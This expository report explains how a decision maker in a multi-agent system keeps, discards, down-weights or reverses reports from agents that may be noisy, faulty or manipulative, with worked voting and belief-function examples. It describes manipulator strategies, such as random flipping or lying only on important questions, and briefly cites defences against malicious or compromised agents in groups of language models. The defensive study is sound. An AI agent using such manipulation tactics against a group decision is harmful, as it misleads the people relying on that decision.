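# Discarding or down-weighting suspect reports before a group decision in multi-agent systems

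## The decision maker's problem and its four options

A multi-agent system is a group of sensors, robots or programs that share a task, each with its own view of the situation. Often one party has to combine the others' reports into a single answer, such as whether a radio channel is free, whether there is a gap in the traffic, or which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. This is a statistical problem when every agent does its best, but it becomes a security problem too when some agents may be sending false reports to cause a wrong answer. The decision maker must then choose how much weight to give each report and whether to discard any.

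A *report* is what one agent tells the decision maker about the question. It may be a yes or a no, a probability, a written answer, or a *subjective opinion*, which consists of three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to one, plus a base rate for the uncertain part. The *decision maker* is whoever receives the reports and settles on one answer; the sensor literature calls it the fusion centre. *Fusion* means combining several reports into one judgement. In the standard set-up, which *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014) describes, all the sensors observe the same phenomenon, and each separately decides whether a signal is present and sends that decision to the fusion centre. The message is often a single bit because bandwidth and energy are scarce, as *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) explains. The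 decision maker therefore receives the sensors' decisions without the observations behind them, and cannot tell from the message alone whether a decision is false.

*A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems* (Müller, Meuser and colleagues, 2019) describes a car about to merge into traffic it cannot see. A roadside unit reports a gap. If the gap is real, the car merges smoothly. If a faulty sensor has missed a vehicle there, the car has to brake hard and, in the worst case, crashes. The report can describe the gap very precisely and still be unreliable. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) warns of a similar weakness in groups of language models, where an error can spread through the whole system when agents use the output of a compromised or hallucinating agent unchecked. Distrusting every agent would not solve the problem, because the same paper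 cites work in which more trust between agents increased their task success, though it also increased their exposure.

The methods come from several fields. Distributed detection with sensors started in military surveillance and later spread to traffic monitoring and to radios that look for unused frequencies. Its basic result for yes-or-no reports is the Chair-Varshney rule, which *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks* (2015) identifies as the best way to combine the decisions that sensors send at one moment. According to *Independence of Sources in Social Networks* (2018), the theory of belief functions, a way of reasoning with partly reliable testimony, goes back to Dempster and to Shafer, who gave it its mathematical form. Online reputation systems score sellers and products from users' feedback, which gives some users a reason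 to forge it. Sensor researchers call a node under an attacker's control "Byzantine", a term from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). In that problem, generals must agree on a plan even though traitors among them may send different messages to different generals. With unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A single decision maker who receives every report does not have to solve that problem, but the votes being counted still include the traitors' votes.

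### Why a report may be wrong

An agent that works as designed can still make an honest error because its observations are noisy. If such errors are independent, they tend to cancel as the number of reports grows, and it is sensible to keep the reports and give more weight to the more accurate agents. This report also counts a fact invented by a language model as an honest error if the model was not aiming at a wrong decision. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) handles such errors with a vote in which agents that hallucinate more carry less weight.

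When a source is faulty, the decision maker should instead correct it if the error is known and ignore it otherwise. Pichon (2019), in *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*, illustrates this with two watches. A broken watch is useless even when it happens to be right, because nobody can tell when that is. A watch that its owner forgot to set back for winter is always an hour fast, so anyone who knows this can subtract the hour. Müller and colleagues point out that ordinary reputation systems rely on past experience, so they react too slowly when a good sensor suddenly breaks or an attacker takes it over.

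A *manipulator* is an agent that chooses its reports to make the decision wrong. Unlike noise or a broken part, it can adapt to the defence. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) models the situation as a game for this reason. If a network filters out extreme measurements, for example, the attacker can falsify by a smaller amount and pass the filter. A defence that works well against earlier false reports may do badly against later ones, and collecting more reports from the same manipulator does not average out its influence.

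*Collusion* is manipulators coordinating what they report. It weakens the most convenient test of an agent, which is to compare it with the others, since that test presumes that most of the others are honest. Müller and colleagues do assume an honest majority nearby, and then relax the assumption by adding a few hidden observers, trusted agents that take their own measurements and stay silent unless something is wrong. The response to collusion, in other words, is to look for evidence from outside the group. (One party can also run several apparent agents, called Sybil identities, and so supply the whole conspiracy alone.)

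The decision maker can see that a report is suspect but not why, so it needs a way to act before it knows the cause.

### What to do with a suspect report

Pichon gives the options a logical basis. When a source reports that the truth is in some set of possibilities, the choice depends on the source's relevance (whether it has useful information on the question) and truthfulness (whether it passes on the information it has). If the source is both relevant and truthful, the decision maker should *keep* the report. If it is irrelevant, the decision maker should *discard* the report and treat every possibility as open, whether or not the source was lying. If it is relevant but lying, the decision maker should *reverse* the report and conclude that the truth is among the possibilities the source ruled out.

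Usually the decision maker is unsure whether a source is reliable, and then it can *down-weight* the report by keeping it but giving it less influence. In Pichon's example, a sensor reports that an aircraft is a glider or a helicopter, and there is a 10% chance that the sensor is unreliable. The decision maker puts 0.9 on "glider or helicopter" and 0.1 on "glider, helicopter or airplane". The 0.1 represents ignorance rather than evidence against the report, so doubting a source is different from believing the opposite of what it reports. This operation is Shafer's discounting, and *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* extends it to sources that may lie.

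Keeping and discarding are then the two ends of one scale. Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015), in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, make this explicit for subjective opinions: with complete trust the decision maker accepts the opinion unchanged, and with complete distrust nothing remains of it but uncertainty. Reversal lies beyond the zero point. (With log-odds weights, the subject of the next section, a reversed report has a negative weight.)

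Current work on language models uses both down-weighting and discarding. In one defence from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), agents first answer ten warm-up questions, and each agent's weight is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right has a weight of 0.64. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) excludes agents it has identified as malicious from the final majority vote, because an attacker who persuaded no one in the discussion could still vote. Exclusion was also common in the older sensor literature. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (2015) contrasts its scheme with a line of work whose only defence was to identify attackers and remove them.

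Reversal is rarer, and Kallas argues that neglecting it wastes information. If the decision maker knows which nodes are attackers, and knows that they always send the opposite of what they observed, it can flip their reports back and cancel the attack. But it has to know both things. Suppose an agent observes wrongly with probability ε and then flips its report with probability P. The report is wrong with probability

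ε(1 − P) + (1 − ε)P.

If honest agents are wrong 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), an attacker that always flips its reports is wrong 80% of the time, and reversing those reports makes them as accurate as an honest agent's. Reversal doesn't help against an attacker that flips half the time, because its reports are wrong 50% of the time and carry no information. Reversal also gives a definite answer only when there are two options, such as "faulty" and "not faulty". If the options are "airplane", "glider" and "helicopter", reversing a report of "airplane" still leaves two possibilities.

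### Seven agents and a machine

Most of the calculations that follow use one small example. Seven agents each report whether a machine is faulty, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. An honest agent is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Given the machine's true state, honest agents err independently. The decision maker goes with the majority. Kallas shows that no other rule does better when all the agents are honest and equally accurate and both answers are equally likely.

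The chance that exactly k of n honest agents are right is C(n, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of n. The chance of a correct decision is the sum of these probabilities over the cases in which the right answer wins. If two of the seven agents are manipulators that always report the wrong answer, and all seven votes count, the right answer needs at least four of the five honest agents' votes.

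| Votes in the count | Honest agents who must be right | Sum | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven honest | at least 4 of 7 | 0.8⁷ + 7(0.8⁶)(0.2) + 21(0.8⁵)(0.2²) + 35(0.8⁴)(0.2³) | 96.7% |
| Five honest, two liars | at least 4 of 5 | 0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) | 73.7% |
| Five honest, both liars discarded | at least 3 of 5 | 0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²) | 94.2% |
| Three honest, two liars, two honest discarded | 3 of 3 | 0.8³ | 51.2% |

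At 73.7%, the vote of seven is less accurate than a single honest agent, who is right 80% of the time. Discarding the two liars recovers nearly all the lost accuracy. The gain of 20.5 percentage points equals the chance that the honest agents split three to two in favour of the truth, the only case in which the liars change a right decision into a wrong one. Lamport and colleagues similarly observed that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. They added that neither plan could then be called bad. That is reasonable when good generals disagree about whether to attack or retreat, but it doesn't apply here, because the machine either is faulty or is not.

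The last row of the table combines two mistakes about agents. A *false exclusion* is discarding an honest agent's report, and a *missed manipulator* is keeping a manipulating agent's report. A wrong verdict on the machine is a separate mistake, which detection theory calls a false alarm or a missed detection. Kallas measures the two mistakes about agents together by plotting the share of attackers that a defence isolates against the share of honest nodes it isolates by mistake. A stricter threshold raises both shares.

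The harm from discarding honest agents depends on who is left. If all seven agents are honest, discarding two lowers the chance of a correct decision from 96.7% to 94.2%, which many decision makers could accept. If two of the seven are liars and both stay in, discarding two honest agents lowers the chance from 73.7% to 51.2%, barely better than a coin toss. Discarding one liar and one honest agent still raises it from 73.7% to 81.9%, because the group then decides correctly if at least three of the four remaining honest agents are right.

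Reversing reports can improve or worsen the decision more than discarding them. If the decision maker reverses the two liars' reports, those votes are always correct, only two honest agents need to be right to complete a majority, and the decision is right 99.3% of the time. A decision maker certain that an agent always lies could even ignore everyone else and do the opposite of what that agent reports. But if the decision maker reverses two honest agents' reports and keeps the liars' reports unchanged, the decision is right only 20.0% of the time. Reversal is therefore an option for someone who is very sure which agents are lying, while discarding is safer for someone who is only fairly sure.

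The liars in this example are also unusually well informed, because they have to know the truth to be wrong every time. The attackers in Kallas's model only flip their own noisy observations. With two attackers of that kind, each right 20% of the time, the majority vote's accuracy would be 81.3% instead of 73.7%.

These figures depend even more on the reports being independent. If the five honest agents all reported the reading of one thermometer, they would be right or wrong together, and discarding both liars would make the group right 80% of the time, not 94.2%. The calculations assume independence until the section on copies, collusion and discussion.

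## Weighting reports when trust in each source is known

Counting the seven agents' votes equally is the best rule only if they are equally accurate. Real agents differ in accuracy, so the decision maker needs to know how many mediocre reports outweigh a good one. This section assumes it knows how often each agent is right; estimating that from past results is a harder problem, covered later. With known accuracies, there is an exact answer for yes-or-no reports, which also covers agents known to lie.

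### The log-odds weight

Let p be the probability that an agent's report is right, whichever answer is true. If the machine is faulty, the agent reports "faulty" with probability p. If the machine is sound, it reports "faulty" with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, a report of "faulty" therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by p/(1 − p), and a report of "not faulty" divides them by the same number. If the agents err independently, the decision maker can apply these factors one after another. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

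ln(odds of a fault) = ln(prior odds) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where wᵢ = ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

Here xᵢ is +1 if agent i reports a fault and −1 if it reports none, and wᵢ is the agent's *log-odds weight*. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the prior term is zero, so the decision maker adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total. No other rule is right more often, because this one picks the more probable answer for every set of reports.

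Researchers in several fields reached this result. Nitzan and Paroush (1982, *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*) and Shapley and Grofman (1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*) proved it for committees of experts. Chow showed the same for combining pattern recognisers, according to *Measurement-based statistical fusion methods for distributed sensor networks*.

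Shapley and Grofman give an example with five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than asking one of the two good voters. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two good voters decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Poor voters can therefore help a group do better than its best member, provided they only affect the decision when the better voters disagree.

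| Chance of being right | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

Three agents with reliabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 have weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker agents' weights total only 1.69, so the weighted vote always follows the best agent. If it reports a fault and the other two report none, the odds of a fault are 9 to 5.44, a probability of 62%. *Are Two Better than One* gives the general condition for three agents: a simple majority beats the best agent only if the two smaller weights add up to more than the largest. That condition fails here, where a majority vote would be right 86.8% of the time and the best agent alone 90%.

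Weighting by trust makes the decision depend more on accurate ratings, so the same weights can do harm if the rating of 0.9 is wrong. Suppose the top-rated agent is a manipulator that always reports the wrong answer. It still outvotes the two honest agents, so the decision is wrong every time. With equal votes, the decision would be right whenever both honest agents were right, which is 49% of the time.

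In the group of seven, even slightly overrating the liars can do harm. The five honest agents have a weight of 1.39 each. If the decision maker takes the two liars for ordinary agents, the group is right 73.7% of the time. If it rates each liar at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the liars' combined weight is 4.39, which exceeds the net weight of 4.16 that four honest agents have when the fifth disagrees with them. The group then decides correctly only if all five honest agents are right, which happens 32.8% of the time.

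Underrating also affects decisions in steps. Shapley and Grofman point out that many different sets of weights produce the same decisions, because the decisions depend only on which groups of voters can win. For the seven agents, any rating of the liars between one half and two-thirds gives them too little weight to overturn even a three-to-two split among the honest agents. The decision is then right 94.2% of the time, exactly as if the decision maker had discarded the liars. A rough rating is often good enough, as long as it doesn't fall on the wrong side of a step.

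An agent's weight doesn't depend on who else is in the group, a fact that Shapley and Grofman themselves call counterintuitive. The agent's influence does depend on the others. In a group with reliabilities 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third agent should decide alone. If the first agent improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule, although the weights of the other two have not changed. (The weights printed in their paper are base-10 logarithms, though the text describes them as natural ones. The choice of base scales every weight alike and so never changes a decision.)

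### False alarms, missed detections and priors

A single reliability figure hides an important difference between sensors. One may raise many false alarms and miss almost nothing, while another rarely raises an alarm but is nearly always right when it does. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the Chair-Varshney rule for this case. Let F be an agent's false-alarm rate, the chance that it reports a fault in a sound machine, and let M be its missed-detection rate, the chance that it reports no fault in a faulty one. Then

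- a report of "faulty" adds ln((1 − M) / F) to the log odds of a fault;
- a report of "not faulty" subtracts ln((1 − F) / M).

Both expressions reduce to the log-odds weight when F and M are equal. Otherwise, an agent's report has one weight when it raises an alarm and another when it doesn't. An agent with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a missed-detection rate of 39% is right 80% of the time on average, like the honest agents in the example, but its alarm has a weight of 4.11 and its all-clear a weight of only 0.93. One alarm from this agent almost balances three all-clears from the honest agents, which have a combined weight of 4.16. A decision maker who knew only the average would give both of its reports a weight of 1.39 and lose most of the information in the alarm.

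The sum starts at the log of the prior odds. If only one machine in a hundred is faulty, it starts at −4.60, and at least six of the seven agents must report a fault before a fault is more likely than not. Shapley and Grofman likewise argue that when a group votes between two alternatives and one is more likely or more desirable beforehand, the group should require a special majority for the other and leave the individual weights unchanged. A decision maker with no prior can instead fix the highest false-alarm rate it will accept and minimise missed detections under that limit. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, show that the best test still compares a likelihood ratio with a threshold, and only the threshold changes.

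The rule requires the decision maker to know both error rates for every agent, but *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that these are not readily available in practice. The rule also requires the agents' errors to be independent. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends it to correlated reports, but the extension needs correlation coefficients of every order, which are even harder to obtain.

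### Reversing a known liar

An agent that is right half the time has a weight of ln(1) = 0. Its report doesn't change the odds, so the formula discards it without a separate exclusion rule. An agent that is right less than half the time has a negative weight. If it is right 10% of the time, its weight is −2.20, and its report of "faulty" is as strong as evidence against a fault as the same report from an agent that is right 90% of the time is as evidence for one. The decision maker should therefore keep this agent's reports.

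That gives a manipulator a good reason not to lie all the time. Suppose that the two manipulators among the seven agents observe the machine as well as the honest agents do, and then flip their reports either always or half the time, with a fresh coin toss for each report. The accuracy of the group depends on whether the decision maker knows about it:

| How often the two manipulators flip | Decision maker counts all votes equally | Decision maker knows the rate and weights accordingly |
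|---|---|---|
| Always | 81.3% | 96.7% |
| Half the time | 90.4% | 94.2% |

A source that always lies does the most damage until the decision maker notices, but then it does none, because the decision maker can reverse its reports. A source that randomly flips half its reports does less damage at first, but the decision maker cannot undo it, so a manipulator that expects to be found out will prefer random flipping.

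A dishonest agent can exploit the formula more effectively by telling the truth on routine questions and lying on important ones. It may be right 90% of the time overall and therefore still have a weight of 2.20 when it lies. No single value of p describes such an agent, and the formula does not protect against it.

Reversing reports also requires knowing which agent to reverse. Shapley and Grofman analyse three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong while each of the other two is right with probability r. Nobody knows which voter is which. If r is 0.8, each voter is right 53.3% of the time on average, so equal weights seem appropriate, and the majority is right 64% of the time. But the voters' errors are not independent. Because one voter is always wrong, any unanimous answer must be false. A decision maker that follows a two-to-one majority and does the opposite of a unanimous vote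 is right 68% of the time. No system of weights can produce that rule, because in a weighted vote an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. Few decision makers will be sure that exactly one voter is always wrong, but the example shows how much the log-odds weights depend on errors being independent.

### Averaging probabilities

Agents often report a probability instead of a yes or no. There are two standard ways of averaging such reports. *Linear pooling* takes the weighted arithmetic mean,

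P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

and *logarithmic pooling* takes the weighted mean of the log odds,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ)),

with weights that add up to one in both cases. (With more than two options, logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.)

Linear and logarithmic pooling differ most when one agent is very sure. Suppose one agent reports a probability of 0.99 and another, who has no idea, reports 0.5. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 0.745 and logarithmic pooling gives 0.91. The logarithmic answer seems better if the first agent knows something, because the second agent's ignorance is no reason to doubt the first.

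A manipulator can exploit the same property. Let three agents report a 0.8 probability of a fault while a fourth, the manipulator, reports something close to zero:

| The manipulator's report | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Under linear pooling, an agent can never move the result by more than its own weight, but under logarithmic pooling, an agent that reports zero forces the result to zero. Down-weighting doesn't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. An agent with a weight of 0.01 has the same veto as an agent with a weight of 0.5. The decision maker must either discard the report or limit how extreme a report may be, for example by treating anything below 0.05 as 0.05.

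Neither average gives a stronger conclusion when agents agree. If two agents both report 0.8, both averages are 0.8. Bayes' rule gives 0.94 if the two reports rest on independent evidence and the prior is one half, because the odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1. The logarithmic formula gives the same result if each agent has a weight of one, because it then adds the log odds instead of averaging them. The right answer depends on whether the second agent has added any evidence, which can't be determined from the reported probabilities alone.

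### Subjective opinions and how to fuse them

A subjective opinion keeps the amount of evidence separate from its direction. Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025), in *PaTAS*, a system for tracking trust through a neural network, use the usual mapping. If an agent has r observations for a proposition and s against it, then

belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W).

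The constant W, usually 2, keeps the uncertainty above zero however much evidence there is. To turn an opinion back into a probability, the decision maker multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, which is one half in what follows, and adds the result to the belief.

Suppose agent A's opinion that the machine is faulty is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This is equivalent to seven observations for a fault and one against, and gives a probability of 0.8 that the machine is faulty. Agent B, a suspect source, reports (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which is equivalent to two observations for a fault and sixteen against, and gives a probability of 0.15.

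*Cumulative fusion* adds up the evidence. The formula, which Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, write out in full, is

b = (b_A u_B + b_B u_A) / (u_A + u_B − u_A u_B), u = u_A u_B / (u_A + u_B − u_A u_B),

and disbelief follows the same pattern as belief. For A and B it gives (0.32, 0.61, 0.07). In terms of observations, nine are now for a fault and seventeen against. B prevails because it claims more evidence, and only B vouches for that claim. In the extreme case, B reports an uncertainty of zero, and the formula returns B's opinion unchanged, whatever A has observed. This is the veto again in another form.

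*Trust discounting* reduces the influence of a less trusted source. A decision maker that trusts B to degree t multiplies B's belief and disbelief by t and adds the remainder to uncertainty. With t = 0.2, B's opinion becomes (0.02, 0.16, 0.82), and cumulative fusion with A's gives (0.68, 0.13, 0.19). The probability of a fault is then 0.77, close to the 0.8 from A's report alone.

Discounting reduces a source's evidence by more than its trust value suggests. At a trust of 0.2, B's eighteen observations count as only 0.44 of an observation, far less than a fifth of eighteen. Even at a trust of 0.9, they would count as about 8.5. In general, a source with trust t can never count for more than 2t/(1 − t) observations, however many it claims to have made. This limit is half an observation at a trust of 0.2, two at 0.5, and eighteen at 0.9. The limit is useful to a decision maker who fears manipulation,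 because B gains almost nothing by inflating its evidence. However, discounting also penalizes honest sources that have a great deal of evidence and a slightly imperfect reputation.

When trust in a source is itself an opinion with its own uncertainty, the formula has two versions. Vasilakes and colleagues and Ouattara and colleagues set t to the probability that the trust opinion implies, so a complete stranger gets a trust of one half. An older version, used as the baseline in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2015), sets t to the belief component alone, so a stranger gets a trust of zero. The choice matters wherever a manipulator can come back under a new name.

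*Averaging fusion* takes the mean of the evidence counts, whereas cumulative fusion takes their sum. Ouattara and colleagues explain when to use each rule through an example of two sensors that estimate whether a room is warmer than 25°C. Averaging is appropriate for sensors of the same type in the same place, because their evidence overlaps. If one sensor is infrared and the other works by contact, each adds new evidence, so cumulative fusion is appropriate. Applying cumulative fusion to overlapping evidence would make the decision maker overconfident, because the uncertainty shrinks with every opinion added.

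| | B at face value | B discounted to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative fusion | (0.32, 0.61, 0.07) | (0.68, 0.13, 0.19) |
| Averaging fusion | (0.30, 0.57, 0.13) | (0.57, 0.11, 0.32) |

In the lower right cell, B's opinion has been discounted to almost nothing, yet including it raises the uncertainty from A's 0.2 to 0.32. Ouattara and colleagues note that an opinion of pure uncertainty has no effect in cumulative fusion but dilutes the other opinions in averaging fusion. If nine agents with no trust at all join A and the decision maker averages all ten opinions, the result is (0.25, 0.04, 0.71). The evidence still points the same way, but it now looks far too thin to act on. A decision maker that uses averaging fusion should therefore remove such sources before averaging, not merely discount them.

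Vasilakes and colleagues used synthetic labels from ten annotators of varying reliability to compare discounting followed by cumulative fusion with majority voting and simple averaging. They tested each method both with all annotators and with the unreliable ones filtered out. With all annotators included, discounting recovered the true labels better than the other two methods. Filtering helped all three, but for recovering the full distribution of labels it helped the discounted version much less, because discounting had already provided most of the benefit of excluding unreliable annotators. The simulated annotators made random mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well discounting or filtering would work against annotators who lie on purpose.

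### Dempster's rule and the two doctors

Dempster's rule is an older way to combine sources in the theory of belief functions. Each source spreads a total weight of one over sets of possibilities. For every pair of sets, one from each source, the rule multiplies their weights and assigns the product to the possibilities the two sets share. If they share none, the rule discards the product. Finally, it scales up the remaining weights so that they total one again.

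In 1979 Lotfi Zadeh published an example that has troubled users of Dempster's rule ever since. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has a brain tumour and allows 1% for meningitis. A second doctor, equally reliable, is 99% sure of concussion and also allows 1% for meningitis. They overlap only on meningitis, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory and scales the remainder up to one. The result is certainty that the patient has meningitis, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

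One can defend the rule here. If both doctors are completely reliable, then the first has ruled out concussion, the second has ruled out a tumour, and meningitis really is all that remains. On this view, the mistake is to treat two people who contradict each other so flatly as infallible. Discounting corrects exactly that assumption. It moves part of each doctor's weight to "any of the three", so that no diagnosis is impossible any longer:

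| Trust in the doctors | Tumour | Concussion | Meningitis | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Both 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| First 1, second 0.99 | 0.980 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

Doubting each doctor by only 1% lowers the probability of meningitis from 100% to 1.5%. The two main diagnoses then tie, which is a fair summary of what the doctors reported. In the last row, the decision maker trusts the first doctor completely and the second 99%, and the first doctor's diagnosis wins almost outright. When sources contradict each other this strongly, tiny differences in trust determine the result. A manipulator with a perfect trust score could rule out any diagnosis by giving it no weight. No source should have a trust of exactly one, for the same reason that no agent should be able to report a probability of exactly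 zero to a logarithmic pool.

Dempster's rule remains disputed even with discounting. Some critics hold that it suits only sources that impose constraints, such as two friends choosing a film that both are willing to see, and that evidence from separate witnesses calls for cumulative fusion instead. The rescaling step also hides how much the sources disagreed. In Zadeh's example, the discarded 0.9999 strongly suggests that at least one doctor is wrong, and a careful decision maker would check it before accepting any diagnosis.

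### Comparing discounting operators

There are other ways to discount an opinion besides multiplying belief and disbelief by a trust score. Cerutti and colleagues started from requirements for a discounting operator. If a source reports that something is certainly true, the decision maker should hold the same belief, disbelief and uncertainty about the report as it does about the source. If the source reports that it doesn't know, the result should be pure uncertainty. Belief in the report should never exceed belief in the source. The standard operator fails the first requirement because it turns distrust of the source into uncertainty about the report instead of disbelief.

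They then devised four operators that meet all three requirements. The simplest divides the report's belief in the proportions of the trust opinion and leaves its disbelief and uncertainty unchanged. The other three do something similar geometrically, treating each opinion as a point in a triangle. To go with these operators, they also introduced a new fusion rule, a weighted average in which each source's weight is the probability that it is trustworthy.

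To compare these with the standard operators, they simulated networks of 50 agents, each with a randomly drawn probability of answering truthfully. The agents first questioned their neighbours between 2 and 29 times to form opinions of them. An explorer then moved through the network, asking agents what they thought of others it had not met. A lying agent answered with a random opinion. The experimenters measured how far the explorer's conclusions were from each agent's true reliability, both as a difference in probability and as a distance between whole opinions.

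One operator from the geometric family beat the standard operators on both measures, by about 5% on probability and 56% on whole opinions. The other three did worse than the standard operators on probability, by 5%, 8% and 19%. On whole opinions, two of the three did better, by 54% and 45%, and one did worse, by 14%.

These percentages come from a statistical test that ranks the differences between paired results, and don't measure how much the error shrank. The median error in probability was 0.141 for the best operator and 0.144 for the standard ones, a difference that hardly matters in practice. The median distance between whole opinions improved clearly, from 0.585 to 0.415. But the true opinion in this experiment had no uncertainty, so the second measure favours any method that leaves less uncertainty. Because Cerutti and colleagues changed the fusion rule together with the discounting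 operator, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

When sources may be deceptive, the standard discounting operator seems safer than the simplest of the new operators because it turns distrust into uncertainty, even though less uncertainty is usually an advantage. The simplest new operator leaves a flat denial at full strength however little the source is trusted, an objection Cerutti and colleagues raise themselves. Applied to suspect B, with a trust opinion of (0.2, 0.8, 0), it turns (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) into (0.02, 0.88, 0.10), which strengthens B's denial of a fault. The new fusion rule then reduces the effect by giving B a weight of 0.2 against A's 1, and the combined opinion is (0.59, 0.23, 0.18). Standard discounting with cumulative fusion gave (0.68, 0.13, 0.19), which relies less on B.

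### Undoing a source's habitual distortion

Discounting throws away the information in a predictable lie, just as discarding does. In 2015, *FUSE-BEE*, by Şensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, extended reversal to subjective opinions. In their example, someone asks whether the road I-87 is blocked. Alice knows nothing about the road and makes up a confident answer. John knows that it is blocked, and swaps the evidence for and against before he replies. The asker should replace Alice's opinion with pure uncertainty and swap John's numbers back.

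The decision maker compares each source's past opinions with its own on the same questions to estimate how often the source is honest, flips its opinion or answers at random. In simulations, ten shared questions were enough for a good estimate. A source that usually flips may still be honest on a new question, so the method groups similar opinions and looks for the combination of behaviours, one for each group, that best explains all the reports given the sources' habits. It then corrects each opinion for the behaviour assigned to its group and adds up the evidence, as in cumulative fusion.

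Şensoy and colleagues tested this on a population in which only 20% of the sources were mainly honest, 30% mainly flipped and 50% mainly answered at random. Each source followed its main habit 70% of the time and each of the other two 15% of the time. The distance between the fused opinion and the truth was about 0.1 with ten sources and about 0.01 with more than 80. For methods that only discounted each source by its average behaviour, the distance stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, even when they also used flipped reports. All the methods did well when the sources almost never departed from their habits, so the gain came from working out what each source was doing on a given occasion. However, the fusion methods were given the true frequencies of each behaviour and did not have to estimate them.

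The three behaviours were fixed in advance, and real distortions may be subtler. In 2016 Şensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, in *SOBE*, let the decision maker discover them. If a source reports r observations for and s against, the method looks for a correction of the form

r′ = a·r + b·s + c, s′ = d·r + e·s + f

that brings the source's past reports into line with what the decision maker later found out for itself. An honest source needs no correction (a = e = 1, and the rest zero). For a source that flips its evidence, b = d = 1 and the rest are zero. An optimist who doubles the favourable evidence needs a = ½ and e = 1. The method finds recurring corrections with the Hough transform, a technique from image analysis for detecting lines and planes among scattered points. It then estimates how often each source calls for each correction.

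The simulated decision maker consulted 50 sources in each of 200 rounds. The sources could be honest, random, flipping, optimistic or pessimistic, and each had a 10% chance per round of taking a new identity to shed its reputation. The mean error in the estimated probability was slightly above 0.2 when no sources were predominantly honest, and fell to 0.02 as the share of predominantly honest sources grew. Şensoy and colleagues report that their method did better than three earlier ones. The identity changes may have hurt it less than one would expect, because the list of known distortions applies to the whole population and remains useful when a source returns under a new identity.

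The method depends on the manipulator distorting its reports in a consistent way. A manipulator that knows about the method can change its distortion once the decision maker has learned it. The decision maker also needs some independent knowledge of the truth to learn from. In the simulations, it observed its own evidence after every round.

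## Evidence about a source: track record and outside signals

To use the log-odds rule, the decision maker has to know how often each agent is right. The report being judged can't show this, so the decision maker has to learn it from the agent's earlier reports, from tests, or from physical facts that the agent doesn't control.

### The beta model

Suppose an agent has been right r times and wrong s times. The *beta model* starts by treating every reliability between zero and one as equally likely, and then applies Bayes' rule to the record. The expected reliability comes out as

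(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) applied the model to online trade. The formula gives the same number as a subjective opinion with W = 2 and a base rate of one half, so a track record converts directly into a trust opinion. An agent with no record gets one half, which gives it a log-odds weight of zero, so its reports don't count until it has shown some reliability.

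Nine right out of ten and ninety out of a hundred are both 90%, but the longer record deserves more confidence:

| Record | Expected reliability | Log-odds weight | Chance that the true reliability is below 0.8 | Chance that it is within 0.1 of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 32% | 67% |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 2.11 | 0.5% | 99.7% |

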